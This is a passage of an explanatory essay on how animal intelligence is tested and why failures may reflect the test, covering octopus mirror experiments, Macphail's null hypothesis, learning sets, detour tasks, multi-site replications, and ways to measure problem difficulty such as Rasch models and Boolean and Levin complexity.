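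Three octopuses each spent 7 to 16 one-hour sessions getting used to a mirror in the tank. In training, a live crab sat in an open glass jar behind a black screen, where the octopus could see it only as a reflection in a mirror in another corner. On the first trial, all three went for the reflection. After 10 to 13 trials each, they had learned to go round the screen to the jar, at least some of the time.

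In the test, the octopus sat in a small chamber against the back wall of the tank, facing a mirror that ran the full width. The chamber was open at the front and top. A projector threw a moving image of a crab onto the back wall, to the left or right of the chamber, where the octopus could see it only in the mirror. To get a real crab, the octopus had to turn away from the reflection and go to the correct side of the back wall. The image had no taste or smell, and nobody was in the room. The experimenters watched by video from next door and released the crabs by pulling on fishing line.

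The three octopuses chose the correct side in 22 of 30 trials (73%). They would do that well by guessing less than one time in a hundred. Their separate scores were 10 of 13, 6 of 9 and 6 of 8, and only the first would be surprising by itself. Guessing would match or beat the second score about one time in four, and the third about one time in seven. The third octopus also chose the right-hand side in seven of its eight trials. Kieseler and colleagues checked whether such habits could explain the combined score by shuffling each animal's choices among its trials. The real combined score was higher than 98% of the shuffled scores.

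The 30 trials leave out 11 in which the octopus touched the mirror after the crab appeared. Excluding these is reasonable because octopuses often explored the mirror for its own sake, but it could have inflated the score. Including them made little difference, as the average score was 69%, still better than chance.

An octopus could get this score in at least three ways. It might know the layout of the tank, recognise that the mirror shows what is behind it, and go to that place. It might have learned by reward that a crab on one side of the mirror means food at a certain spot, without connecting the reflection to the place. Or it might have left the chamber heading for the reflection, seen the image on the back wall, and turned round.

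The last of these doesn't fit most of the correct trials. In 59% of them, the octopuses climbed over the side wall of the chamber, which took them away from the reflection before they could see the back wall. They also tended to pick a side at the start, and once they had, they never crossed to the other. In the other 41% of correct trials, the octopus went out by the front and could have seen the image. A stricter test would count only the trials in which the octopus climbed out over the side, whether or not it went the right way.

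Learning by reward is harder to rule out. In a flat mirror, something behind you on the left also appears on the left, so an octopus could succeed by following a simple rule like "go back on the side where the crab appears". It got a real crab every time the rule worked.

Kieseler and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that the octopuses did more than this. The octopuses climbed over the wall towards a place they couldn't see. They went to the bottom of the tank, where the image was, although the reward came from above. And all three chose correctly on their first test trial, although it required a different turn from the one they had practised. The second reason seems weak, because the live crab sank after its release, so an octopus would end up eating it on the floor. The first-trial result would be the best evidence if there were more animals, but three octopuses that were guessing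 would all choose correctly one time in eight.

Kieseler and colleagues accept that their experiment wasn't designed to settle the matter, and call for more animals and for tests of whether the skill carries over to new arrangements of the mirror. One useful arrangement might be two mirrors meeting at a right angle, which put the reflection on the opposite side from the object, so an octopus following the simple rule should go the wrong way. Kieseler and colleagues also say that the octopuses behaved inconsistently even in late trials, perhaps because of hunger or mood.

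In Dartmouth's *Study Shows Octopuses' Impressive Ability to Navigate Space*, senior researcher Peter Tse compares the skill to learning to use a rear-view mirror and says octopuses might have internal maps of their surroundings. The comparison is good, partly because a driver can also learn to use a mirror without thinking about how mirrors work.

### Different octopuses and short lives

Results that vary this much between octopuses may depend on which ones were in the experiment. Richter and colleagues found that octopuses that were good at one part of their puzzle weren't necessarily good at the next. One animal took 4 days to learn to open the box and 24 to learn to get it through the hole. Another took 16 days to learn the first part and at most 7 to learn the second. The researchers suggest that forceful handling might help an octopus open a box but hinder it in easing the box through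 a hole.

In *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023) examined why individual octopuses perform differently, using records of 54 octopuses caught by fishermen in the Bay of Naples. Over 12 days, each octopus was presented with live crabs, unfamiliar objects, another octopus solving a problem, and a clear box with a crab inside. The box had three plugs, which the octopus could open by pulling, unscrewing or sliding.

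Octopuses that were quick to approach new things reached the box sooner and were more likely to get into it, but they didn't open it any sooner. The octopuses that opened it fastest had done best on a separate learning test, in which they had to avoid a ball that gave a mild shock. So curiosity and learning seem to help at different stages. An experimenter who recorded only whether the box was open at the end couldn't have told the two effects apart.

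The octopuses also differed depending on where and when they were caught. Those from spring and summer were younger and more willing to approach new things than those from autumn and winter. Those from one stretch of the bay had larger brains and learned to avoid the ball faster than those from another. These are only correlations, many of them modest, and Dissegna and colleagues looked at so many measures that a few could have arisen by chance. But most experiments use wild octopuses with unknown histories, and a group of four caught in the same place in the same month could easily be unusual.

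Small groups make it hard to generalize about octopuses. One of the four Rostock octopuses completed more than one reversal, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the proportion of octopuses that would do so runs from under 1% to about 80%. All seven of Richter's octopuses solved the box, which suggests that at least 59% of similar octopuses could. However, Richter and colleagues had picked animals that were healthy, fed readily and had adapted well to people, so that estimate doesn't cover octopuses like Charles.

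More animals would help, but octopuses are difficult to keep and don't live long. Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, usually live around a year, according to kingcnut. Training in Rostock took about six months per animal. Three of the ten octopuses that Kieseler and colleagues obtained completed the study. The others took part only in pilot work or reached *senescence*, the decline before death, in which an octopus stops eating, hides from familiar things and moves about without purpose.

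Aging complicates experiments on octopus learning because an octopus is oldest when it has had the most practice. If its scores on reversals drop late in training, the experimenter can't easily tell whether it has reached the limit of what it can learn or is dying. Kieseler and colleagues removed an octopus only after it had shown all the signs of decline for seven days in a row. This rule avoids discarding an animal for one bad day, but it may let a few days of poor performance into the data.

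Researchers could separate the two by starting octopuses of different ages on the same problem, or by occasionally retesting an octopus on an easy task it had already mastered. If it also failed the easy task, difficulty would not explain its failure on the hard one.

### Giving the octopus some control

In nearly all of these experiments, the researcher decides when a trial starts, what the octopus sees and how it can respond. Marcelo Magnasco, a neuroscientist at Rockefeller University, and Diana Reiss, a psychologist at Hunter College known for building devices that dolphins can operate, want to give octopuses more control. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes one of their projects, in which octopuses explore an "interactive wall" with one or more arms. The wall lets the researchers study how an octopus combines information from different arms and senses. They also hope to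 offer the octopuses choices about the experiment's conditions.

Researchers chose octopuses partly because almost all the other animals studied for their intelligence are highly social, which makes it hard to know which features of intelligence come from living in groups. Octopuses grow up alone with no one to teach them, so any of these features they share with apes, dolphins or parrots are less likely to have come from social life.

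Their newer project runs from December 2025 to November 2027, and Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The Nature of Non-Terrestrial Intelligences* lists three studies. The first will compare how octopuses behave with another octopus and with their own reflection. The second will record an octopus's skin patterns during the active phase of its sleep, after it has encountered unfamiliar camouflage backgrounds.

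The third will give octopuses ways to control their surroundings and test whether they learn better when they can choose. This bears on the complaint that octopuses do badly because they aren't interested. If that's right, an octopus that can start its own trials or change something in its tank should stay with a problem longer and learn it in fewer trials.

A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because a tank with more going on may keep an octopus alert whether or not the octopus controls the changes. To test whether the octopus likes being in control, researchers would need a comparison, such as a second octopus that gets the same changes in light or water flow but can't cause them. Because octopuses differ so much from one another, the two would also have to swap roles halfway through, while both were still young enough to be interested.

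## When an animal fails a test, is the fault in its mind or in the test?

One of the Rostock octopuses was right half the time over 440 trials and never learned its first reversal. It may have been unable to learn it, or something about the screen, the food or the tank may have interfered. In the 1980s Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, argued that the same doubt applied to every comparison between species that psychologists had made.

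### Macphail's null hypothesis

In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) reported that he had surveyed decades of learning experiments on non-human vertebrates and found no difference between species that only a difference in intellect could explain. He therefore proposed that, until someone showed otherwise, psychologists should assume that no non-human vertebrate species is more intelligent than any other, which he called the null hypothesis. He attributed humans' superior intelligence to an inborn device for acquiring language.

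His argument depends on *contextual variables*, which are differences in perception, movement, motivation or procedure that change a score without any difference in intellect. Everybody agrees that species differ in eyesight and appetite, but whether they differ in intellect is in dispute, so an experimenter who sees a gap in scores has to rule out the known differences before claiming the unknown one. The experimenter can't simply equalise the conditions, because there is no sense in which a goldfish and a rat can be equally hungry.

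Macphail's best example concerns disappointment in goldfish. In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets, then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed down, and soon ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had 16. They seemed to be comparing the reward with what they expected. In 1967 Lowes and M. E. Bitterman tried this with goldfish, cutting the reward from 40 worms to 4, and the fish kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman, who ran much of the comparative research of the time, concluded that fish learn habits but form no expectations. In his view, a fish would learn to respond to a signal but would never link one signal or event with another.

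Bitterman's own later work contradicted this. He trained goldfish to nose a target that showed a white line on a coloured background, such as a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. The fish then learned to choose between the two lines alone, and after that between the two colours alone. They learned the colours faster when the rewarded colour had earlier appeared with the rewarded line. So the fish had linked lines with colours, the kind of link they were supposed to lack.

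Goldfish rarely slow down when their reward shrinks, but rats don't always slow down either. Rats in a runway don't show this effect when a strong sugar solution becomes a weak one, or when the food starts to arrive late. Rats about 24 days old show it clearly with milk but only marginally with pellets, while older rats show it with both. Macphail thought nobody should base a theory of the fish mind on the goldfish's failure until psychologists understood why rats sometimes fail too, which seems fair.

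### What his critics said

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Macphail's hypothesis is very hard to refute because an ingenious defender can attribute any failure to a contextual variable. In his reply, the psychologist Roger Thomas complained that Macphail would not give way until experimenters reported consistent failures by particular species. Journals rarely publish failures, with good reason, since contextual variables might explain them. Evidence against Macphail therefore tended to go unpublished.

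Other critics held that there is no general intellect to compare, because evolution has given each species its own learning mechanisms, suited to its way of life. Macphail had already considered this view in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) and found the evidence for it unconvincing. In 1987 he replied that studying an animal's natural skills can't settle the matter. If a good forager could not solve any artificial problem, that would suggest it has only special-purpose skills, but a great many species do learn artificial problems.

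Macphail was less persuasive about songbirds. Suppose a songbird and another bird do equally well on every laboratory problem, but only the songbird can learn a song. He would say that they have the same intellect and that song learning isn't part of it, because it didn't help the songbird with the laboratory problems. But excluding every ability that only one species has makes it easier to conclude that all species are equal.

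More recent reviewers disagree. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* agrees with Macphail that vertebrate species do not differ in the kinds of thing they can learn. It holds that they do differ in degree, mainly in how much the experimenter has to allow for contextual variables. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) draws on research with birds to argue that intelligence does vary between species, and that some intelligent behaviour involves more than learned associations.

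The proposal about allowances is interesting because it would have researchers measure what they usually treat as a nuisance. If one species learns a rule with almost any apparatus and another learns it only when the setup is exactly right, the first has a more robust ability. But the comparison is fair only if experimenters have tried as many kinds of apparatus with one species as with the other, and they almost never have.

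### Learning to learn, by sight and by smell

The best-known case of a revised conclusion about an animal's abilities involves Harry Harlow's monkeys, which got better at new discrimination problems the more of them they solved. In an experiment published in 1949, Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, put two objects on a tray, one of them with food under it, and replaced them with a new pair after a few trials. On the first trial with each pair, the monkey could only guess, but the result told it what to do next. If the object it chose had food under it, it should choose that object again, and if not, it should switch. Psychologists call this strategy *win-stay, lose-shift* and the gradual improvement over many problems a *learning set*.

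Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 pairs, one per problem. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that they were right on the second trial 52% of the time over the first 8 problems and more than 90% over the last 112.

Other psychologists saw a way to rank species. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to Learn*, describes a 1965 graph by J. M. Warren that plots the percentage correct on the second trial against the number of problems. A rhesus monkey reached 85% after 400 problems. A rat and a squirrel reached only 60% after 1,800. A 1970 version by William Hodos covered 16 species. A child at the top was always right after 100 problems, while a tree shrew at the bottom was still at 50% after 1,000.

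By 1974 Warren had changed his mind. He accepted that nobody could tell how much other animals' poor scores were due to their eyesight, since primates see colour, depth and fine detail better than most mammals. He cited an experiment published that year by Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz, who gave rats smells to choose between instead of objects.

*Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) reports that rats trained with objects were right only about 75% of the time on the second to tenth trials after 78 problems, while rats trained with smells improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys. The claim about smells goes a little beyond what Slotnick and Katz could show. Thomas points out that they reported how many problems the rats solved with one error or none, rather than the percentage correct on the second trial, which is the figure everyone used for monkeys. Their apparatus also presented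 one scent at a time, so the rats were deciding whether to respond, not which of two things to pick.

In a later experiment, Bailey and Thomas (1998) gave three rats 60 problems of five trials each. To get food, the rats had to push aside the correct scented ping-pong ball from a set of several. Thomas reports that they averaged 87% on the second trial over problems 16 to 30, and 81% over problems 16 to 60. Warren's monkey performed about as well after 400 problems, though three rats are a very small sample.

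Rats new to a laboratory might also improve with practice simply because they lose bad habits, such as always going left, without learning any strategy. Slotnick, Hanford and Hodos (2000), in *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?*, tested this by training some rats on many pairs of odours and others repeatedly on the same pair. Both groups had plenty of time to lose their bad habits. Given a new pair, the rats trained on a single pair began at chance, while those trained on many pairs made few or no errors.

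So rats can learn to learn, and the graphs had mostly reflected eyesight. But a rat's mind may still differ from a monkey's. Fagan and Olton, in *Spatial Learning Set Acquisition in Rats*, noted that rats had readily shown the ability only with smells, so it may be tied to their sense of smell and not available for everything they learn. If so, the visual test did find a real limit on how widely rats can use the ability.

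Monkeys' scores also depend on the apparatus. Medin describes a procedure in which a monkey first sees one object alone, with or without food under it, and then chooses between that object and another. Monkeys usually do about 10 percentage points better when the first object had no food. In an unpublished experiment, Harlow and a colleague put the single object over the middle food well, which the monkeys had encountered only in their earliest practice. The difference was five times its usual size, which implied that the monkeys had learned almost nothing from finding food there.

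### A bigger mirror, a rival and a plate that disappears

Elephants once seemed unable to recognise themselves in a mirror. In the usual test, researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it touches the mark on its own body. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. His mirror was small for an elephant and out of reach. Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss later gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about 2.4 metres square that they could touch and look behind. The researchers reported in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006) that one of the three, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head with her trunk. The other two did not. One success was enough to refute the claim that elephants can't do this, but we can learn little from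 three elephants about how many can.

Experimenters changed the social situation in their tests of chimpanzees. In the 1990s Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, one of whom could not see them, for instance because she had a bucket over her head. The chimpanzees begged from both about equally, as though they had no idea what seeing involves. But wild chimpanzees usually compete for food rather than ask a helpful stranger for it. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, put a low-ranking chimpanzee and a high-ranking one on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food in it. One piece was in the open, and the other was behind a barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. Low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece, but this preference disappeared when the barrier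 was transparent.

Povinelli and a colleague failed to replicate the competition result in 2002. Hare's colleagues at Leipzig replicated it in 2007 and attributed the disagreement to the layout of the test, because the space around the food affects how the two animals compete for it. Critics also suggested that a low-ranking chimpanzee might have learned that rivals go for food in the open, without understanding what those rivals can see. Chimpanzees showed a skill in competition that they had not shown when begging, but researchers still disagree about what that skill is.

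The third case reverses the usual ranking of primates above fish. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish. Some clients live nearby and will wait to be cleaned, while others are passing through and leave if they have to wait, so a cleaner gets more food by serving the visitors first. *Adult cleaner wrasse outperform capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orang-utans* (Salwiczek et al., 2012) describes a test of this choice using two plates that looked different but held the same food. If the animal ate from the "visitor" plate first, it could then eat from the other. If it began with the "resident" plate, the experimenters took the visitor plate away.

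Adult wrasse caught in the wild learned this quickly, and learned it again when the experimenters swapped the plates' roles. Most of the capuchins, chimpanzees and orang-utans were still at chance after 100 trials. Young wrasse also did badly, and Salwiczek and colleagues think the adults had learned the rule by cleaning fish on the reef. If so, the adults already knew the rule that the primates had to discover from the plates. Capuchins did better in later experiments that presented the choice differently.

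In each of these cases the new test suited the animal better, but it also differed in other ways. Copying a problem from an animal's life makes it easy for the animal to show what it can do, but it also makes it more likely that the animal has met the answer before. The wrasse test in particular can't separate these two effects.

### The clear tube

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014), the largest comparison of this kind, covered 567 animals of 36 species, from small birds to great apes. In one of its two tests, the animal first learned to get food out of an opaque tube by going round to an open end. The experimenters then replaced it with a clear tube, and the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food and bumping into the side. In the other test, the animal learned to find food in one container and then saw the experimenter move it to another.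 Species with larger brains generally did better, and total brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body.

The tube test needs no language or long training, but it assumes the animal knows that clear things can be solid. An animal that has never encountered glass or plastic may bump into the tube because it can't tell that anything is there. Practice with the opaque tube showed that every animal wanted the food and could reach round for it, but not whether it could perceive a clear wall, which it first faced in the test.

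For *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* (2018), van Horik and colleagues raised pheasants under identical conditions and gave them two tests with transparent obstacles, a tube and a barrier. Birds that had experience with one obstacle did better on the other, so they had learned something general about transparent things. A bird's score on one test poorly predicted its score on the other, which is hard to explain if both measure self-control. Birds that were more persistent on a separate task made more wrong attempts. Some of what looked like poor self-control may therefore have been persistence, which can help an animal solve problems in other circumstances.

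The link with brain size has exceptions too. Ravens, crows and jackdaws did about as well as great apes on the tube test, despite having far smaller brains (Kabadayi et al., 2016). The results of the 36-species study probably do partly reflect self-control, since experience with plastic is unlikely to explain the whole pattern across so many species. But the score for any one species could easily be too low.

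Temperament can have the same effect. O'Connor and Vonk (2022), in *Scaredy-cats don't succeed*, gave 52 captive cats of 13 species, including lions, ocelots and snow leopards, a box that they could open in three ways to get food. Cats that zookeepers had rated as fearful and aggressive, or as cautious, were less likely to open it within 15 minutes. A species of nervous animals could therefore score badly on such a box even if its members were good at solving problems.

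### The best score over every possible test

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo put their advice to look for each subject's best interface into a formula. In simplified form, it is

*U* = max over θ of score(θ)

where θ (theta) stands for one *configuration* of the test, such as a particular brightness, picture size and time limit, and *U* is the subject's ability. In the full version, the score at each θ is the one the subject would settle at if testing went on forever, averaged or otherwise combined over a whole family of tasks.

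Nobody can try every configuration. Suppose an experimenter has tried three, and the animal's true long-run scores on them are 52%, 60% and 55%. *U* is then at least 60%. A fourth configuration that gives 40% leaves this minimum unchanged, and one that gives 85% raises it to 85%, but no result can lower it. The best score from any limited search is therefore a minimum estimate of the animal's ability. A string of failures shows only that the search hasn't yet found a configuration that works, and it took 17 years to get from Povinelli's mirror to the Bronx Zoo's.

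Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe how a tester might search for the right configuration. The tester picks a task, a configuration and an amount of time, records the result, and uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. After a poor score, the tester can try an easier task or a different configuration. After a good one, it makes sense to keep the configuration and try a harder task. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that the tester can never be sure of having found the right configuration, even with a fixed channel such as a screen or a loudspeaker.

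One weakness of the formula in practice is that experimenters never see an animal's true long-run score, only its score from a limited number of trials, which includes some luck. If an animal that is guessing does one session of 20 trials on each of ten interfaces, it will score 50% on average, but the best of its ten sessions will average about 67%. Taking the maximum picks out the lucky session. For the same reason, researchers who repeated brain recordings on coma patients counted more and more of them as "conscious". The remedy is to retest the animal on its best-scoring interface and count only the new trials.

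The other weakness is that the best interface may give the answer away, as Clever Hans's questioners did. The formula works only if the experimenter has excluded every such interface.

The verdict on whether the animal or the test is at fault can change more than once. Psychologists have asked whether pigeons, like people, remember something less well after a signal that they can forget it. A pigeon saw a colour, and then a second signal told it whether a memory test would follow. When experimenters surprised the birds with a test after the "no test" signal, their memory was poor, as predicted. But the signal also meant that no food was coming, so the birds may have lost interest. Zentall describes how the effect disappeared when the pigeons could earn food after that signal by making an easy choice. He and two colleagues then reasoned that people forget one item partly because they turn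 to rehearsing others, and these pigeons had nothing else to rehearse. The researchers changed the task so that the birds had to remember the signal to forget the colour, and the effect returned.

Someone who stopped after the second version would have concluded that pigeons can't do this, based on a better-controlled experiment than the first. Researchers have spent decades revising tests for pigeons in this way, but most species have had only one or two experiments. A table of what each species can do therefore partly reflects how long people have kept trying.

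### When a failure does count

A failure can be evidence that an animal lacks an ability without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the animal would have been to pass if it had the ability. Suppose an experimenter thinks a species is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and that an animal lacking it will always fail. If an animal with the ability would pass the test nine times in ten, a failure lowers the chance that the species has it from 50% to about 9%. If it would pass only three times in ten, the chance falls only to about 41%. Experimenters can't directly measure how likely an animal with the ability is to pass, but they can make it more likely.

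One way to tell is Bitterman's method of *systematic variation*. If rats solve a problem and goldfish don't, the goldfish may not have been hungry enough. So the experimenter tests goldfish at several levels of hunger. If they fail at every level, and rats succeed over a wide range of levels, hunger probably isn't the reason. The experimenter then varies the brightness of the lights, the size of the reward and so on in the same way, until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left.

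Macphail approved of the method but noted that hardly anyone used it, because it is so slow. Varying five variables one at a time from a standard set-up, with four levels each, takes 16 conditions. Testing four octopuses in each condition would require 64 animals, each trained for about six months at the Rostock pace. Varying things one at a time can also miss a combination that works. For example, the young rats reacted to a smaller reward with milk but barely with pellets, since both the rat's age and the type of food mattered. Testing every combination of the five variables would take 1,024 conditions.

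A simpler check is to see whether the animal can solve an easier problem through the same interface. The rats with the scented balls could. In each problem they chose among three balls, two that smelled the same and one that smelled different, and the different one was always correct. (The experimenters put food under all three balls so that its smell couldn't guide the rats.) Rats that had learned the general rule "choose the odd one" would have been right on the first trial of a new problem. These rats were at chance on first trials but usually right by the second. So they could smell the difference, push the balls and remember which smell had been rewarded, and they wanted the food. This makes their first-trial failure much stronger evidence that they hadn't learned the rule.

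Failing one version of a test isn't conclusive. Zentall's pigeons hardly learned to choose the odd one out of three coloured lights, and many never got past about 50%, which they reached by favouring one colour. With five lights they learned quickly, and with 25 they learned very quickly, although a random peck would be right only 4% of the time. The odd light probably stood out from a background of identical ones. Rats might also find an odd smell more easily among more balls, but they have to sniff the balls one by one, so the odd one may not stand out. One could also object that using 25 lights turned a test of reasoning into a test of seeing. Experimenters often have to decide whether a change has improved the interface or created a different task.

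The easier problem also has to use every part of the interface that the hard one uses. Povinelli's elephants passed an easier test by using the same mirror to find hidden food, so the mirror did give them information. But an elephant can find food in a mirror without seeing much of itself, or walking up to the mirror to find out what it is. The opaque tube was a flawed check on the clear one for the same reason, since it didn't use every part of the interface that the clear tube did.

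The last precaution is to have other laboratories run the test, since a single colony may be unusual or its keepers may do things oddly. In *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research* (2019), a group called ManyPrimates gave the same memory test to 176 primates of 12 species at 11 sites. An experimenter hid food under a cup while the animal watched, then let it choose a cup immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. The immediate test is an easier version of the task with the same interface. An animal that does well with no delay but badly after 30 seconds has probably forgotten where the food was, because it evidently could see the cups and choose one, and wanted the food. By 2022 the group had tested 421 animals of 41 species. Scores fell as the delay grew, and closely related species had similar scores. Apes did best as a group, followed by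 the monkeys of Africa and Asia.

Such projects can show that an interface works less well than people thought. Dogs' ability to follow a pointing finger had seemed one of the most reliable findings about them. In *ManyDogs 1* (2023), 20 sites tested 455 dogs with two cups, one of which hid food. In one version, a person made eye contact, said the dog's name and pointed briefly at the cup with the food, using the arm farther from it. In the other, the person cleared their throat and pointed without eye contact. Dogs beat chance in both versions, and their performance did not differ between them. But they followed the point less often than researchers expected from earlier studies, which the group attributes partly to the style of pointing.

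All 20 sites pointed in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show how well dogs follow pointing in general. Repeating a test in many places rules out local problems, such as an unusual colony or a careless experimenter. But every laboratory will reproduce a fault in the test's design, so a multi-site project reveals more about failures when it also gives different sites different versions of the test.

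## How can the difficulty of a problem be measured for different minds?

A fault in the test may make any single score too low. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by giving an animal several problems through the same interface and comparing its scores. A dull reward or a short time limit should lower all the scores, so the hardest problem should stay the hardest. A subject's *difficulty pattern* is the order in which it finds a set of problems difficult, and how much harder it finds some than others.

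Suppose a rat scores 95%, 85% and 70% on problems A, B and C, and a goldfish scores 80%, 70% and 60%. The goldfish does worse on every problem, which a poor interface could easily explain. But if the goldfish scores 80%, 60% and 70%, it finds B harder than C, while the rat finds C harder. Weak appetite doesn't readily explain that, because the goldfish was no hungrier during C than during B. The goldfish may be learning differently. The interface still has to be good enough to keep scores above chance, because if an animal gets 50% on everything, its scores can't be used to rank the problems by difficulty.

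The interface can add more difficulty to some problems than to others. If one problem involves telling two colours apart and another doesn't, poor colour vision alone could make the first harder. The problems should therefore share their stimuli, responses and rewards, and differ only in which answers are correct. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a set of problems like this, which researchers still use to test theories of learning.

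### Six ways to split eight objects

Three features with two values each, such as square or triangle, black or white, and large or small, make eight objects. There are 70 ways to put four of them in group A and the other four in group B, but many of these problems are equivalent. For example, putting the squares in A is the same kind of problem as putting the black objects in A. Counting equivalent problems once leaves six types, numbered I to VI. The table shows four of them.

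| Object | Type I | Type II | Type IV | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black square | A | A | A | A |
| Small black square | A | A | A | B |
| Large white square | A | B | A | B |
| Small white square | A | B | B | A |
| Large black triangle | B | B | A | B |
| Small black triangle | B | B | B | A |
| Large white triangle | B | A | B | A |
| Small white triangle | B | A | B | B |

In type I, only shape matters. In type II, black squares and white triangles go in A. Size is irrelevant, and neither shape nor colour helps on its own, because half the squares and half the black objects are in A. In type IV, an object belongs in A if it has at least two of the properties square, black and large. In type VI, it belongs in A if it has exactly one or all three of these properties, so changing any single feature moves it to the other group. In types III and V, as in type IV, one feature sorts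 six of the eight objects correctly and leaves two exceptions.

The subject sees one object at a time, assigns it to A or B, and learns whether the answer was right. Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student did two of the problems, stopping after 32 correct answers in a row or after 400 trials.

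On average, the students made about 4 errors on type I, 13 on type II, 24 on III, 26 on IV, 30 on V and 57 on VI. The differences among III, IV and V were small enough to be due to chance. From easiest to hardest, the order was therefore I, then II, then III to V together, then VI, as Shepard and his colleagues had found. The students did better on their second problem than on their first, but the order was the same for both.

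### Counting errors and passes

The simplest measure of difficulty is the number of errors a subject makes or trials it takes to reach the criterion. The two counts usually rank problems in the same order, but they can differ in how much harder they make one problem look than another. Students in the study by Nosofsky and colleagues took 44 trials on type I and 85 on type II, which makes type II look about twice as hard. But both figures include the final run of 32 correct answers. Without it, they are 12 and 53, and type II looks more than four times as hard.

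Difficulty is harder to measure when a subject never reaches the criterion, because its error count is then only a minimum. This happened in only 6 of the students' 240 attempts, but it eventually happened to all four Rostock octopuses.

An alternative is to record whether each subject passes or fails each problem and fit a *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It treats the result as a contest between the subject's ability and the problem's difficulty:

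*P* = e^(*a* − *d*) / (1 + e^(*a* − *d*))

*P* is the probability that the subject passes, *a* is its ability, *d* is the problem's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. A subject with an ability of 1 would pass problems of difficulty −1, 0 and 2 about 88%, 73% and 27% of the time. If a worse interface lowered its ability from 1 to 0, it would pass the same problems about 73%, 50% and 12% of the time. The three difficulties stay the same even though the gaps between the percentages change.

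The model also lets an experimenter compare the difficulty of two problems without knowing the subjects' abilities. Among subjects who passed exactly one of the problems, the odds that it was the first are e^(*d*₂ − *d*₁), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two difficulties, and these odds don't depend on ability. If 30 rats pass only the first problem and 10 pass only the second, the second is harder for rats by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the numbers for goldfish are 10 and 30, the order of difficulty is reversed for them, even if one species is far better at both problems.

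The model assumes that a subject with no ability to solve the task always fails, so a pass must be hard to achieve by guessing, such as reaching a strict criterion within 20 sessions. The model also needs far more subjects than most octopus laboratories have. Even with enough subjects, the tasks may be unreliable. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* notes that the precision of the tasks in many earlier sets of animal tests was unknown, so a weak correlation between two tasks might only reflect measurement noise.

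### The length of the rule

An experimenter can also estimate difficulty from the problem itself, before testing anyone. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) proposed that the longer a concept's shortest logical description, the harder the concept is to learn. He measured length by counting the features mentioned in a description that uses only "and", "or" and "not". Type I can be described as "square", which has length 1, and type II as "(black and square) or (white and triangle)", which has length 4. The lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly matches the order of difficulty for people.

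He then tested people on 41 kinds of concept with three or four features, using pictures of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. People were less accurate on concepts with longer descriptions. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. Together, these effects explained about half the variation in accuracy.

The match with the six types depended on a mistake. Finding the shortest description is hard, and Feldman's method didn't always find it. For type IV, his formula is equivalent to "square and not (white and small), or triangle and black and large", which mentions six features. But "(square and (black or large)) or (black and large)" picks out the same objects with five. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found that the shorter formulas no longer predicted the human order. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird,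 in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, give the correct lengths as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. By that measure type III should be as easy as type II, but people find it harder.

The lengths also depend on which logical operations the learner has. If "either X or Y but not both" counts as a basic operation, type II needs only two features and type VI only three. Type VI should then be easier than type IV, but people clearly find it harder. Nobody knows which of these operations are easy for an octopus.

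People don't seem to look for the shortest description. When Goodwin and Johnson-Laird had people work out how three switches controlled a light, only 2% of the descriptions they gave were as short as possible. The researchers instead measure difficulty by counting the separate possibilities a learner must keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. This count is 1 for type I, 2 for types II and III, 3 for types IV and V, and 4 for type VI. It explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's results, slightly more than rival measures, but it doesn't distinguish type II from type III.

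### Program length and running time

Many problems, such as continuing a sequence, have no neat list of features. A more general measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pattern. This takes no account of how long the program runs, and there is no general method for calculating it, because a shorter program might still be running and nobody can always tell whether it will ever finish. The computer scientist Leonid Levin got round this by adding a charge for time:

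Kt(*x*) = min over *p* of [length(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*)]

Here *x* is the pattern, *p* is any program that produces it on a chosen reference computer, length(*p*) is the program's length in bits, and time(*p*) is the number of steps it takes. "Min" means that the value is the lowest total among these programs. Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that takes 16 steps is longer but has a lower total, 25 + 4 = 29.

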